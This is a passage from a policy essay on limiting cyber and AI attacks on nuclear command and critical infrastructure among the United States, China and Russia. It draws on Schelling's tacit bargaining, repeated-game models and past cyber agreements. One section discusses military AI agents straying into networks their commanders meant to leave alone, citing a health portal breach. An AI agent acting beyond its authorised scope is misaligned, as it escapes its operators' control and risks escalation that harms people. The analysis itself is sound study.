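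The American position has changed most. Under Biden, the United States supported non-binding statements on military AI and drafted one of its own. Under Trump, it has opposed such statements or declined to join them. A later president could reverse this again, so Beijing and Moscow have less reason to rely on an American promise unless it is hard to abandon. China has preferred to abstain or stay away, which lets it avoid a commitment without being blamed for opposing one.

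The assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026. On 4 December, a UN conference of 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear powers to keep theirs under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of those 75 countries has nuclear weapons, so they can press the nuclear powers but cannot offer cuts in return.

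### The Shenzhen declaration

A few hours after the APEC session on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin held an unprecedented three-way summit. Their joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three cover reform of the UN, the supply of refined petroleum and criticism of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

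Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, but it came with no arms reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*).

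The declaration doesn't mention AI or cyber operations, although Trump and Xi had both spoken about AI in the same city that day. Officials could still raise AI in nuclear command as one of the "nuclear risks". Attacks on power and water would be harder to include, unless they argued that a blackout might start a war that turned nuclear.

Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, but that the Chinese had asked in reply whether he would cut his own by 2,000. He called that "a hard thing to do". Xi repeated that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association noted that his published statement left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

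If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing has said what it would want in return, which it had not done in public. The condition may also be missing because the host was being polite and wanted the day to go well. Kimball said the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks, and that the world needed more than "diplomatic theater and photo opportunities".

### Why three parties are harder than two

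A nuclear bargain between the United States and China would also depend on Russia. If the United States cut 2,000 warheads and China stopped building, the United States would have about 1,700 usable warheads and China 620. Washington might accept that ratio if China were its only rival. But Russia would still have 4,400, so Washington would need a Russian cut too, and Moscow would ask for something in return that Beijing could not provide, such as limits on American missile defence.

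The three countries also have no agreed starting point. When Washington and Moscow negotiated New START, their arsenals were similar enough for both to accept the same ceiling. The table applies several simple rules to the estimated stockpiles of January 2026.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | Who would object most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present numbers | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | China, which would stay far behind |
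| Everyone cuts by half | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 | China, whose second strike is the smallest |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | The United States and Russia, since China could add 380 |
| United States cuts 2,000, China stops building | 1,700 | 4,400 | 620 | The United States |

The three governments also disagree about what to count. New START limited deployed warheads, but China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so the same rule would hardly affect China. A limit on all warheads would include China's, but inspectors would have to enter storage sites that none of the three has opened to the others.

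None of the three countries can count the AI that the others hold for use against command systems, so negotiators have no baseline and couldn't work out a fair exchange between AI and warheads.

Fear of facing two rivals at once makes each government want a larger margin. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress advised the United States to prepare to deter Russia and China simultaneously. Suppose Washington took this to mean having as many warheads as both together, and Moscow wanted as many as the United States and China together. Writing *A*, *R* and *C* for the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, the two demands are:

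*A* ≥ *R* + *C* and *R* ≥ *A* + *C*

Substituting the second into the first gives *A* ≥ *A* + 2*C*, which is possible only if China has no nuclear weapons. Neither government has stated its aim so crudely, but any move toward such an aim leads to the same conflict.

A second rival also raises the level of trust needed. In the stag hunt described earlier, restraint was the better choice for a country that thought its one rival was more than 50% likely to hold back. If two rivals decide independently and cheating by either would spoil the agreement, each must be at least 71% likely to hold back (0.71² ≈ 0.50). In the harsher version, where the threshold was 83%, each must be about 91% likely to do so. If Moscow and Beijing coordinated, the chance that both would hold back could be higher, but so could the chance that both would cheat.

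Having two rivals also makes it harder for Washington to punish a violation. Suppose American engineers find an intruder in a command network and think there is a 70% chance that it is Chinese and a 30% chance that it is Russian. If Washington ends its restraint towards China, it has a 30% chance of punishing a country that kept its word. A Russian agency that wanted the agreement between Washington and Beijing to fail could copy Chinese methods to cause this mistake.

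If Washington and Beijing agreed without Moscow to give up AI tools for attacking nuclear command, each would want an exception for tools aimed at countries outside the agreement. The United States would keep some for use against Russia, and Chinese officials would have no way of knowing whether the same tools would also work against China's network.

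## How unspoken restraint could work, and the evidence for it

Rivals that can't negotiate a limit sometimes keep one anyway, through what is called tacit bargaining. In the Korean War the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb China, and its enemies did not bomb American bases in Japan. No treaty required this, but each side could see what the other was leaving alone and could have changed its own behaviour in reply.

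In tacit bargaining, the United States, China and Russia would not have to admit to having hidden access or say where it was, as they would in formal talks. But CNAS considers it rare for countries to restrain themselves without any formal agreement.

### Finding a limit without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the standard account in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) asked people to coordinate with a partner they couldn't talk to. When he told them to meet someone in New York, without giving a place or time, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. These answers are correct only because each person expects the other to think of them. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

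In another test, closer to a military conflict, participants played opposing commanders who each wanted as much land as possible but also wanted to avoid a battle, so both had to draw the same boundary on a map without communicating. About two-thirds drew it exactly along the map's only river, and the other 15 people drew 14 different lines. The map had several roads, so a commander who chose one couldn't expect the other to choose the same one. Schelling admitted that his samples were small and unscientific.

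He concluded that an unspoken limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. "No gas" was clear enough for both sides to follow in the Second World War, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. He also concluded that the parties may have to accept a limit that favours one side, because it is the only limit both can recognise. If they break it, they may not find another in time to stop the conflict growing.

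Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints passages from Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence*, that apply the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. Schelling argues that if a country may use ten, it is hard to explain why it may not use eleven. He adds that in tacit bargaining a country makes its proposal through its actions, so the proposal must be simple, and that only the threat of a reply in kind can enforce it.

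Critics doubt that governments read each other's actions so well. The politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) gives the example of bombing a quarter of Hanoi and sparing the rest. By Schelling's reasoning, North Vietnam should have understood this as a measured threat, but the blog argues that both the message and the government receiving it are more complicated than that. *War's Logic* (2021) points out that one side can break a tacit agreement without warning, or that the agreement may never have existed.

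Reports of American code in Russia's power grid show the difficulty. Washington may have let the story become public as a limited warning, but the Kremlin's spokesman responded by speaking of a possible cyber war.

### Digital limits that both sides could recognise

The table applies Schelling's reasoning to some possible limits on attacks through networks.

| Possible limit | All or nothing? | Would the victim notice a breach? | Main weakness |
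|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption of nuclear command | Yes | Probably, but perhaps not the cause | Some systems also serve conventional forces |
| No deaths | Yes | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Deaths can be indirect |
| No blackouts in peacetime | Yes | Within minutes | Rivals may disagree about when peace has ended |
| No hidden access to power grids | Yes | Often not for years | The access may look like spying |
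| Only a little hidden access | No | Often not for years | Nobody can say how much is too much |
| No AI in cyberattacks | Only in its wording | Rarely | AI and human attackers can cause the same damage |

"No blackouts in peacetime" is probably the best candidate for an unspoken rule. Millions of people would notice a violation without help from inspectors, and a government could show its own restraint by not causing blackouts. Engineers would still have to rule out a storm or a faulty transformer, and experts disagreed about how much of the Caracas blackout was caused by hackers. But investigators can study a failed power system openly, without seeing the attacker's computers.

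An attacker would also give up little by accepting this limit. A peacetime rule would let China keep the option it values most, which is to disrupt American ports and utilities in a war over Taiwan. The rule would therefore give Americans no protection once a war began.

"No deaths" is equally simple but harder to apply. If an attacker cuts off a city's water and a patient dies in hospital a week later, the attacker may blame the hospital's poor preparations. The limit would also permit any disruption, however long, that killed no one.

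A rule of "no disruption of nuclear command" would protect the target most dangerous to attack, but its boundary is unclear. In a regional war, China might think the rule allowed it to jam a satellite that carried both nuclear and conventional messages, while Washington thought China had broken the most important limit. Rivals could exempt such dual-use systems, but that would leave much of the network unprotected. If they protected all of them instead, their armed forces would lose some valuable conventional targets.

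### When a repeated game makes restraint worthwhile

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country got 5 for attacking a rival that held back, 3 if both held back and 1 if both attacked. But the United States, China and Russia face this choice year after year, and each can decide whether to hold back based on what the others did the year before.

Suppose two countries each refrain from attacking until they notice the other cheating, and then attack in every later round. Let *d* be the weight a country puts on the next round, so that if *d* is 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same gain now. Let *q* be the chance in each round that the rival notices cheating.

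A country that always holds back gets 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A country that cheats until its rival notices gets a total of *V*:

*V* = 5 + *d*[(1 − *q*)*V* + *q*/(1 − *d*)]

The 5 is the gain from cheating in the first round. After that, the cheating either continues unnoticed or comes to light, in which case both sides attack and get 1 a round from then on. Solving for *V* and comparing it with 3/(1 − *d*) shows that holding back is at least as good as cheating when:

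*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

With these payoffs, a country that cheats gains 2 in each round before its rival notices and loses 2 in each round afterwards. The longer cheating stays hidden, the more a country must care about the distant future for the later losses to outweigh the early gains. The examples below are guesses about how easily a rival might notice each kind of cheating.

| Chance that the rival notices each year | Example | Smallest *d* that supports restraint |
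|---|---|---|
| 100% | A blackout in a large city | 0.50 |
| 50% | An intruder in a well-monitored utility | 0.67 |
| 10% | An intruder in a small utility | 0.91 |
| 1% | An attack tool on the attacker's own computers | 0.99 |

The formula gives the conditions under which restraint can last, but it doesn't show that it will begin. If each country expects the other to attack every year, attacking remains the best reply. The two countries also need to recognise the same limit, and Schelling's idea of focal points explains how they could do so without an explicit agreement.

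The weight a government puts on the future depends partly on whether it expects peace to last. Suppose Beijing would put a weight of 0.95 on next year if peace were certain. Restraint could then hold even if Washington had only about a 5% chance of noticing a violation each year. If Beijing thought there was a 20% chance of war before next year, the weight would fall to 0.76 (0.95 × 0.8), and Washington would need about a 32% chance of noticing. Fear of war therefore weakens the bargain when both countries need it most. It also makes hidden access more valuable, because the government that holds it might soon need to use it in a war.

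Restraint in a repeated game also depends on the victim being able to retaliate in the next round. A successful attack on nuclear command could remove that ability, so restraint would have to depend mainly on the attacker's fear that the attack will fail.

### Why it is hard to see a rival hold back

An unspoken deal depends on each side seeing what the other does and responding to it. In the Korean War, both sides would have known at once if anyone had used a nuclear weapon. But a country can't respond to hidden access to its power grid until someone finds that access. A country that has given up its access to another's grid also can't show that it has, because a network with no intruder looks the same as one with a well-hidden intruder.

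A year without disruption is weak evidence of restraint. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing has decided never to disrupt American nuclear command. Suppose also that without such a decision, Beijing would still leave the network alone in 95% of years, since it would have little reason to attack except in a war. One year without disruption should then raise Washington's estimate only from 50% to 51%, and ten such years should raise it to about 63%.

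Schelling suggested building trust in small steps. If two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, whoever gives first risks a million. If they divide the money into small donations and take turns, neither ever risks more than one donation.

Washington and Beijing could try something similar by leaving each other's hospitals alone, then water systems, then power companies. But unlike the donors, who can see each other's donations, neither government can easily see whether an intruder has left. If American engineers found nothing in hospital networks for a year, Chinese intruders might have left or might have hidden better.

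Large operations are easier to notice than small ones. If an attacker is inside 50 utilities and each has an independent 10% chance of detecting the intrusion in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 99.5%. This helps explain how the United States discovered Volt Typhoon even though the group stayed hidden in some networks for at least five years. On the same assumption, a single foothold in a command network would have only a 10% chance of being discovered in a given year, and it could do far more harm.

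No public evidence shows that the United States, China or Russia has ever disrupted another's nuclear command. The reason might be restraint, in which each side holds back because the other does. It might be deterrence, in which a state fears punishment whether or not its rival is holding back. Or it might be a lack of opportunity, because a state had no way in or no war in which disruption would help. The best evidence of restraint would be two rivals that each had access and a reason to use it, but held back.

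### American and Russian threats of a nuclear reply

The Russian doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024 lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, 2024). The wording doesn't specify a means of attack, so a cyberattack could qualify. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russia carried this condition over from its 2020 doctrine.

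The American warning appeared in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy. Like the 2010 review, it reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances". According to NTI, a nuclear risk reduction group, the 2018 version added that these could include significant non-nuclear attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or command and warning systems. *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reported that a Pentagon leader called this clarification stabilising. It also reported that John Rood, the department's policy chief, declined to speculate about what would bring a nuclear response, including whether a massive cyberattack would.

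The Biden administration's 2022 review referred more vaguely to a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. The wording may soon change again. *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons Use* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed an NBC News report that the Pentagon was preparing a new nuclear strategy with more emphasis on tactical weapons, which are meant for use in a regional war.

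China can't make the same threat without weakening its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. American and Russian planners therefore face a less explicit warning against disrupting Chinese command, although Chinese leaders might still launch if they thought a nuclear attack was under way.

These statements are evidence of deterrence. Each government describes how it might respond to an attack on its own nuclear command, but neither promises to leave the other's alone. Still, both governments single out the same target, which could help them treat nuclear command as a focal point. The American warning of 2018 was much broader, since it also covered attacks on civilian infrastructure with no nuclear role.

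Deterrence and tacit bargaining also conflict over how clear limits should be. Schelling's limits work when both sides know exactly where they are, but Russia's doctrine lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence, and Rood also kept his answer vague. Uncertainty may keep a cautious attacker away from nuclear command altogether, but a bolder one may guess that jamming a single satellite is safe.

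Crossing Russia's nuclear threshold, or at least coming close, doesn't automatically bring a nuclear response. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed several long-range bombers in June 2025, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Neither attack disabled Russia's ability to retaliate, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons it could use to exploit the damage. Moscow might have judged the same attacks by the United States very differently.

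The threats may help explain why nobody has openly attacked a rival's command system, but there are other good explanations. The three countries haven't fought each other directly, the networks are hard to enter, and an intruder who got in would want to stay hidden until a war. A threat to use nuclear weapons in response to an intrusion that killed nobody is hard to believe. It is most credible when an attack on a command system comes with other signs of a first strike.

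### Biden's list of sixteen sectors

On 16 June 2021, President Biden met Putin in Geneva and tried to set an explicit limit. He told reporters that certain infrastructure should be "off limits to attack, period, by cyber or any other means", according to MeriTalk, and that he had given Putin a list of the sixteen sectors the United States defines as critical. Reuters reported that these included energy, telecommunications, health care and food, and that the two leaders had agreed to have experts work out what was off limits.

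Biden also made a threat by asking Putin how he would feel if ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. Verdict reported that, by Biden's account, Putin replied, "It would matter." S&P Global's *Biden tells Putin to keep cyberattacks off energy, critical facilities* (2021) reported that Putin denied his government had any role in the recent shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line.

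Biden's pipeline question was good tacit bargaining because the threatened reply matched the offence. In passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling observes that governments tend to respond in kind, so if one restricts diplomats' travel, the other does too. By threatening Russian pipelines, Biden showed Putin what he cared about and roughly how far he would go.

The list was a much weaker limit. Its sixteen sectors cover a large part of the American economy, including commercial buildings such as hotels and shopping centres, and attackers had already hit all sixteen, according to Verdict. Washington would be retaliating constantly if it had to punish every intrusion, but ignoring most of them would show Moscow that the list meant little. Two days after the summit, Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Cyber Red Line Is Prime for Putin Challenge, Experts Say* (2021) cited experts who expected Putin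 to test Biden and thought Russian attacks would be hard to deter.

The list also covered both state operations and criminal attacks. Criminals seeking money attacked Colonial Pipeline, and Washington wanted Moscow to restrain such groups. A government can more easily order its own intelligence officers to leave a power grid alone than stop every criminal on its territory. A narrower demand, such as no state-caused blackouts, would have been easier to meet and to check.

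Russia has not caused a known blackout in the United States since then, although it cut off power in Ukraine in the same period. Moscow probably had some opportunity to do more in the United States. In 2018, American agencies accused Russian government hackers of getting into energy companies' networks and collecting information about their control systems.

Russia's restraint toward the American power grid looks more like deterrence than a bargain over the list Biden handed it. Russia had apparently not cut off American power before it received the list either, so there is no change for the list to explain. The public record also shows no matching American promise about Russian infrastructure. A blackout in the United States would risk a direct conflict with a nuclear power, while one in Ukraine added little to a war that Russia was already fighting.

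### China's remarks in Geneva

At another meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked years of Volt Typhoon intrusions into U.S. ports, water utilities and other targets to American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. This startled American officials, who were used to denials. Paganini (2025), in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, identifies the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the foreign ministry.

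The *Journal* described Wang's remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission, according to Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. SecurityWeek reported that American officials concluded the intrusions were meant to scare the United States away from involvement in a conflict over Taiwan. All of this comes from unnamed people describing a private meeting, and nobody has published what Wang said.

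If the account is accurate, China found a way to threaten the United States with its intrusions without revealing any that were still secret. American agencies had already exposed some of them, so Beijing only had to hint that it was responsible for those. The ambiguity also let it keep denying the operation in public. But not everyone in the room appears to have understood the remarks in the same way, and in a crisis a president would have to rely on someone's interpretation of such a hint.

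One of Schelling's games illustrates that a threat sometimes works only if it comes with a promise, because the other side has no reason to give way if it expects to suffer regardless. China would threaten to disrupt American infrastructure if the United States fought for Taiwan, and promise to leave it alone if the United States stayed out. The reported remarks contained at most the threat. Without a believable promise, American officials had good reason to keep searching for the intruders.

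Lack of opportunity is a poor explanation for why China hasn't disrupted American utilities, because the intruders had already reached a control system in at least one case. Deterrence probably plays a part, as does China's interest in saving the access for a war. That interest alone would be enough reason for China to hold off, even if Washington offered nothing in return, so the Geneva remarks are better evidence of coercion than of mutual restraint.

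### Competition below the level of war

The American researchers Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) see a broader unspoken agreement. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, they argue that governments constantly work against each other through networks but seem to accept an upper limit. Governments steal secrets, interfere in elections and rob banks, but generally avoid operations with effects equivalent to an armed attack. The researchers adapted the idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle", a limited war whose participants accept some rules without necessarily discussing them.

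Fischerkeller and Harknett think governments have tacitly settled the upper boundary but are still working out which activities below it are acceptable. Their word "agreed" doesn't mean that Washington approves of Chinese theft or Russian election interference. They support "persistent engagement", in which US Cyber Command continually contests rivals' operations, partly because they expect repeated contact to teach each side what the other will tolerate.

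Their main evidence is how rarely cyber operations have led to armed conflict. They attribute this to the structure of the internet, which lets a government reach valuable targets at any time without sending soldiers across a border. A government can therefore gain a lot through many small operations and has little reason to start a war. In a book with Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command, they also predicted that cyber warfare would be rare. According to a review in War on the Rocks, this idea held up during the early part of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

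Both researchers had close ties to the American military, and their theory supported the approach that Cyber Command had adopted. That doesn't make the theory wrong, but their evidence has another possible explanation. Maschmeyer's work suggests that most cyber operations may be too weak or slow to cause damage on the scale of an armed attack. If few governments can cause that much damage, staying below that level is weak evidence of restraint.

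The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, Russia cut off power in Ukraine, and American hackers reportedly cut off power in Venezuela. No comparable attack by the United States, China or Russia on another of the three is publicly known. The United States and Russia evidently had the skill and willingness to disrupt physical systems, but they did so in countries without nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than a general rule against disruption does.

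Even this comparison is imperfect, because the attacks on Ukraine and Venezuela accompanied military operations, whereas the three large powers have not fought each other. The sabotage in Iran is the best counterexample, because it happened outside open war. The pattern therefore supports the idea that deterrence works in peacetime, but it provides little evidence about a war over Taiwan.

In a reply published by Lawfare, Miller and Pollard disputed that an agreed competition could be confined to cyberspace, though they saw value in learning through tacit bargaining, with explicit messages where these would help. Their objection matters for infrastructure because a government could respond to a cyberattack that cut power to a hospital with sanctions or missiles instead of a cyberattack of its own. Its choice could also depend on its rival's recent actions elsewhere, such as in the South China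 Sea.

The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that scholars treat a crisis as different in kind from everyday competition and war. A limit that holds through years of routine spying may therefore not hold when both navies are at sea and leaders expect fighting to start.

Fischerkeller and Harknett acknowledge that their boundary could fail if some governments try to make very disruptive operations seem normal, if others misjudge what is acceptable, or if a country that keeps losing the competition chooses war. The first danger has probably grown since 2019, because American officials now speak openly about attacks on infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, reported that in September 2026 officials were previewing a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations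 and AI.

### Spies, impostors and stray agents

Two governments could end an unspoken limit by mistake even if both wanted to keep it. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) takes two terms from earlier RAND research. Inadvertent escalation happens when a country deliberately does something without realising that its rival will see it as a serious step. Accidental escalation happens when an operation has effects that the people who ordered it did not intend.

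Spying could easily cause inadvertent escalation, because the victim often can't tell it from preparation for an attack. Suppose American engineers find a Chinese intruder in a warning network. If Washington treats every such intrusion as cheating, the unspoken limit won't last long, but if it treats them all as spying, China can prepare an attack without penalty. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, also warns that governments may differ over which operations are acceptable.

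A victim also has to know whom to punish. Suppose Washington has a 50% chance of noticing a violation in a given year and, if it does, a 40% chance of identifying the culprit confidently enough to respond. The chance to use in the formula is then 20%, and the weight a rival must put on the future rises from 0.67 to 0.83. An impostor, such as a Russian agency copying Chinese methods, would make the culprit harder to identify.

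Mistaken accusations also weaken restraint. Suppose a country notices real cheating half the time, but in 20% of years an innocent event looks like cheating and ends the arrangement. The required weight again rises from 0.67 to 0.83, because a government gains less from good behaviour if it may be punished anyway. Even if neither government ever cheated, their restraint would last only five years on average.

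AI agents add a new way for accidents to happen, as the breach of the Australian health portal showed. Suppose a military runs 1,000 agents in a year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of straying into a network that its commanders meant to leave alone. There is a 63% chance that at least one will. The rival would see an intrusion by a military system and have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered it. The government responsible might not know about the intrusion until its rival complained.

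An agent's speed also leaves less time to signal restraint. Schelling's commanders could advance to the river and stop, and the enemy would see them stop. An agent that moves through a dozen networks overnight may cross the limit before anyone notices it approaching.

AI could also strengthen restraint by helping defenders find intruders. If it raised the chance of detecting hidden access from 10% to 50% a year, the minimum weight a rival had to put on the future for restraint to hold would fall from 0.91 to 0.67. This would help only if defenders could also tell who was responsible and whether the intruder was just spying.

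Governments could make the arrangement less fragile by forgiving some violations. Suppose each side always notices cheating but retaliates for only two rounds before both return to restraint. A government that cheated would gain 2 at once and lose 2 in each of the next two rounds, so restraint could hold if *d* were at least 0.62. That is higher than the 0.5 required when retaliation is permanent, but one mistake would no longer end the arrangement. A two-year penalty might suit a brief blackout that an agent caused by accident. An intrusion into nuclear command would be much harder to forgive, because a government that waited to find out whether it was a mistake might lose the ability to retaliate.

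## Promises to leave infrastructure and nuclear command alone

In a written promise, a government can name the targets it will spare, so rivals don't have to infer them from its behaviour. The United States, China and Russia made several written promises about cyber operations between 2013 and 2015. None clearly stopped a government from doing something it badly wanted to do, although one may have reduced commercial theft for a while.

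### American and Russian cyber links, 2013

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on a set of confidence-building measures. Their aim, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, was to keep a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis. There were four main steps:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
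- The nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, linked since 1987 and staffed around the clock, would also carry questions about cyber incidents.
- A voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.
- A working group would assess new threats and propose further measures.

None of this prohibited attacks on any target. The working group first met in November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* (2013). Four months later Russia annexed Crimea, and Washington suspended the group's parent commission.

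The link between the nuclear centres survived. On 31 October 2016, Obama's government used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. By then Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. The link gave Washington no new way to make Moscow heed the warning. It probably lasted because both countries needed the centres for nuclear notifications anyway, whereas the working group depended on officials being willing to meet.

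### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs that infrastructure's service to the public.

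On 23 December 2015, the day of the first Russian attack on Ukraine's grid, the General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by the norms.

The norm's wording gives governments a lot of leeway. It covers only conduct that already breaks international law, so a government at war can argue that a power station was a lawful military target. Each country also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical. Hidden access that damages nothing doesn't clearly break the norm. If the American account of Volt Typhoon is right, China could stay inside American utilities' networks for years and violate the norm only when it switched something off.

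UN members reaffirmed the norms by consensus in 2021 and again in 2025, when they agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security. Between those dates, Russian hackers caused another blackout in Ukraine. The norm against attacking infrastructure has lasted because governments can endorse it without changing much of what they do. A victim can still accuse an attacker of breaking a rule the attacker accepted, but the norm provides no penalty.

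### Commercial theft and the Russia-China pact

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in 2014, and in the weeks before the announcement, U.S. officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions.

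The security company FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal, and FireEye thought Xi's military reforms and American pressure had contributed. In December 2018 the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign of theft from companies. At best, the promise reinforced a change already under way, and it didn't hold once relations worsened.

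This promise had advantages that one about nuclear command would lack. Companies that lost trade secrets could report the theft, and Washington could punish Chinese companies without risking a war. Beijing also gave up only one kind of spying, and both countries could keep stealing military and political secrets.

The *New York Times* reported shortly before the summit that the two governments were also discussing a promise not to be the first to disrupt the other's infrastructure in peacetime. The leaders' announcement contained no such promise and only welcomed the UN experts' work. If the report was right, the two governments did not agree on the promise even when both wanted a successful summit and China faced sanctions.

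Russia and China had gone further on paper that May, signing an agreement on "information security" in which each promised not to carry out computer attacks or other unlawful interference against the other's information resources. Journalists called it a non-aggression pact. It doesn't seem to have ended spying. In 2022 the security company Check Point described a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against Russian defence research institutes. Neither country is publicly known to have carried out a disruptive attack on the other, but they were becoming closer partners and had little reason to attack each other's infrastructure.

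### Cold War rules on warning and command networks

Washington and Moscow made narrower promises about each other's command systems decades earlier, in two agreements that China did not join. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each promised to notify the other at once if it saw signs of interference with its missile warning systems, or with related communications, that could create a risk of nuclear war. In a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, each promised that its armed forces would not interfere with the other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment.

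SIPRI suggests using the 1989 agreement and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as models for rules on military AI. Both regulate behaviour without restricting weapons. The 1972 agreement, for example, prohibits warships from simulating attacks on the other side's ships. SIPRI expects governments to resist bans on whole capabilities because they want the advantages, so it seeks rules on provocative activities instead.

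SIPRI's examples include an Australian, British and American plan to test AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that photographed an American naval base in Virginia. SIPRI also wants steps to ensure that uncrewed vehicles are never used to carry nuclear weapons or to target nuclear infrastructure.

Such rules are much better suited to activities that the other side can see. A captain can see another ship come too close, and guards can see a drone over a missile base. But a ship that listens for submarines looks the same whether AI or a sailor analyses the recording. Violations would be easier to recognise if a rule kept uncrewed vehicles a certain distance from missile submarines, though a navy might have to reveal its submarine's location to complain of one.

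The 1989 rule on command networks had the same weakness as the UN norm, since it covered only interference that caused physical harm. An intruder who copied messages or left a dormant foothold would not clearly have broken it. The rule also applied only in peacetime.

### Forbidding the attack or the machine's decision

Recent proposals are worded similarly but would restrict very different things. Pavel Sharikov, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, proposed the broadest in the EastWest Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*. Under his proposal, American and Russian leaders would jointly declare that they do not intend to attack each other's critical infrastructure, such as nuclear command systems, "with cyber or AI technologies".

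In his response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, suggested a narrower arrangement in which the United States and China would each promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. The promise would supplement the statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear decisions.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) contains two more proposals, which came out of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings has held with Tsinghua University since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command autonomously or deciding on its own to use nuclear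 weapons. He also wants to protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

The oldest detailed plan is in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It considers a formal promise by the United States and China not to enter the core of each other's nuclear command systems through computer networks at all. The table applies each proposal's wording to a cyberattack on nuclear command.

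| Proposal | A person orders an attack that uses no AI | A person orders an attack that uses AI | An AI agent starts an attack by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharikov | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Levite and colleagues | Forbidden, if it enters the core | Forbidden, if it enters the core | Forbidden, if it enters the core |
| Kahl | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sisson | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
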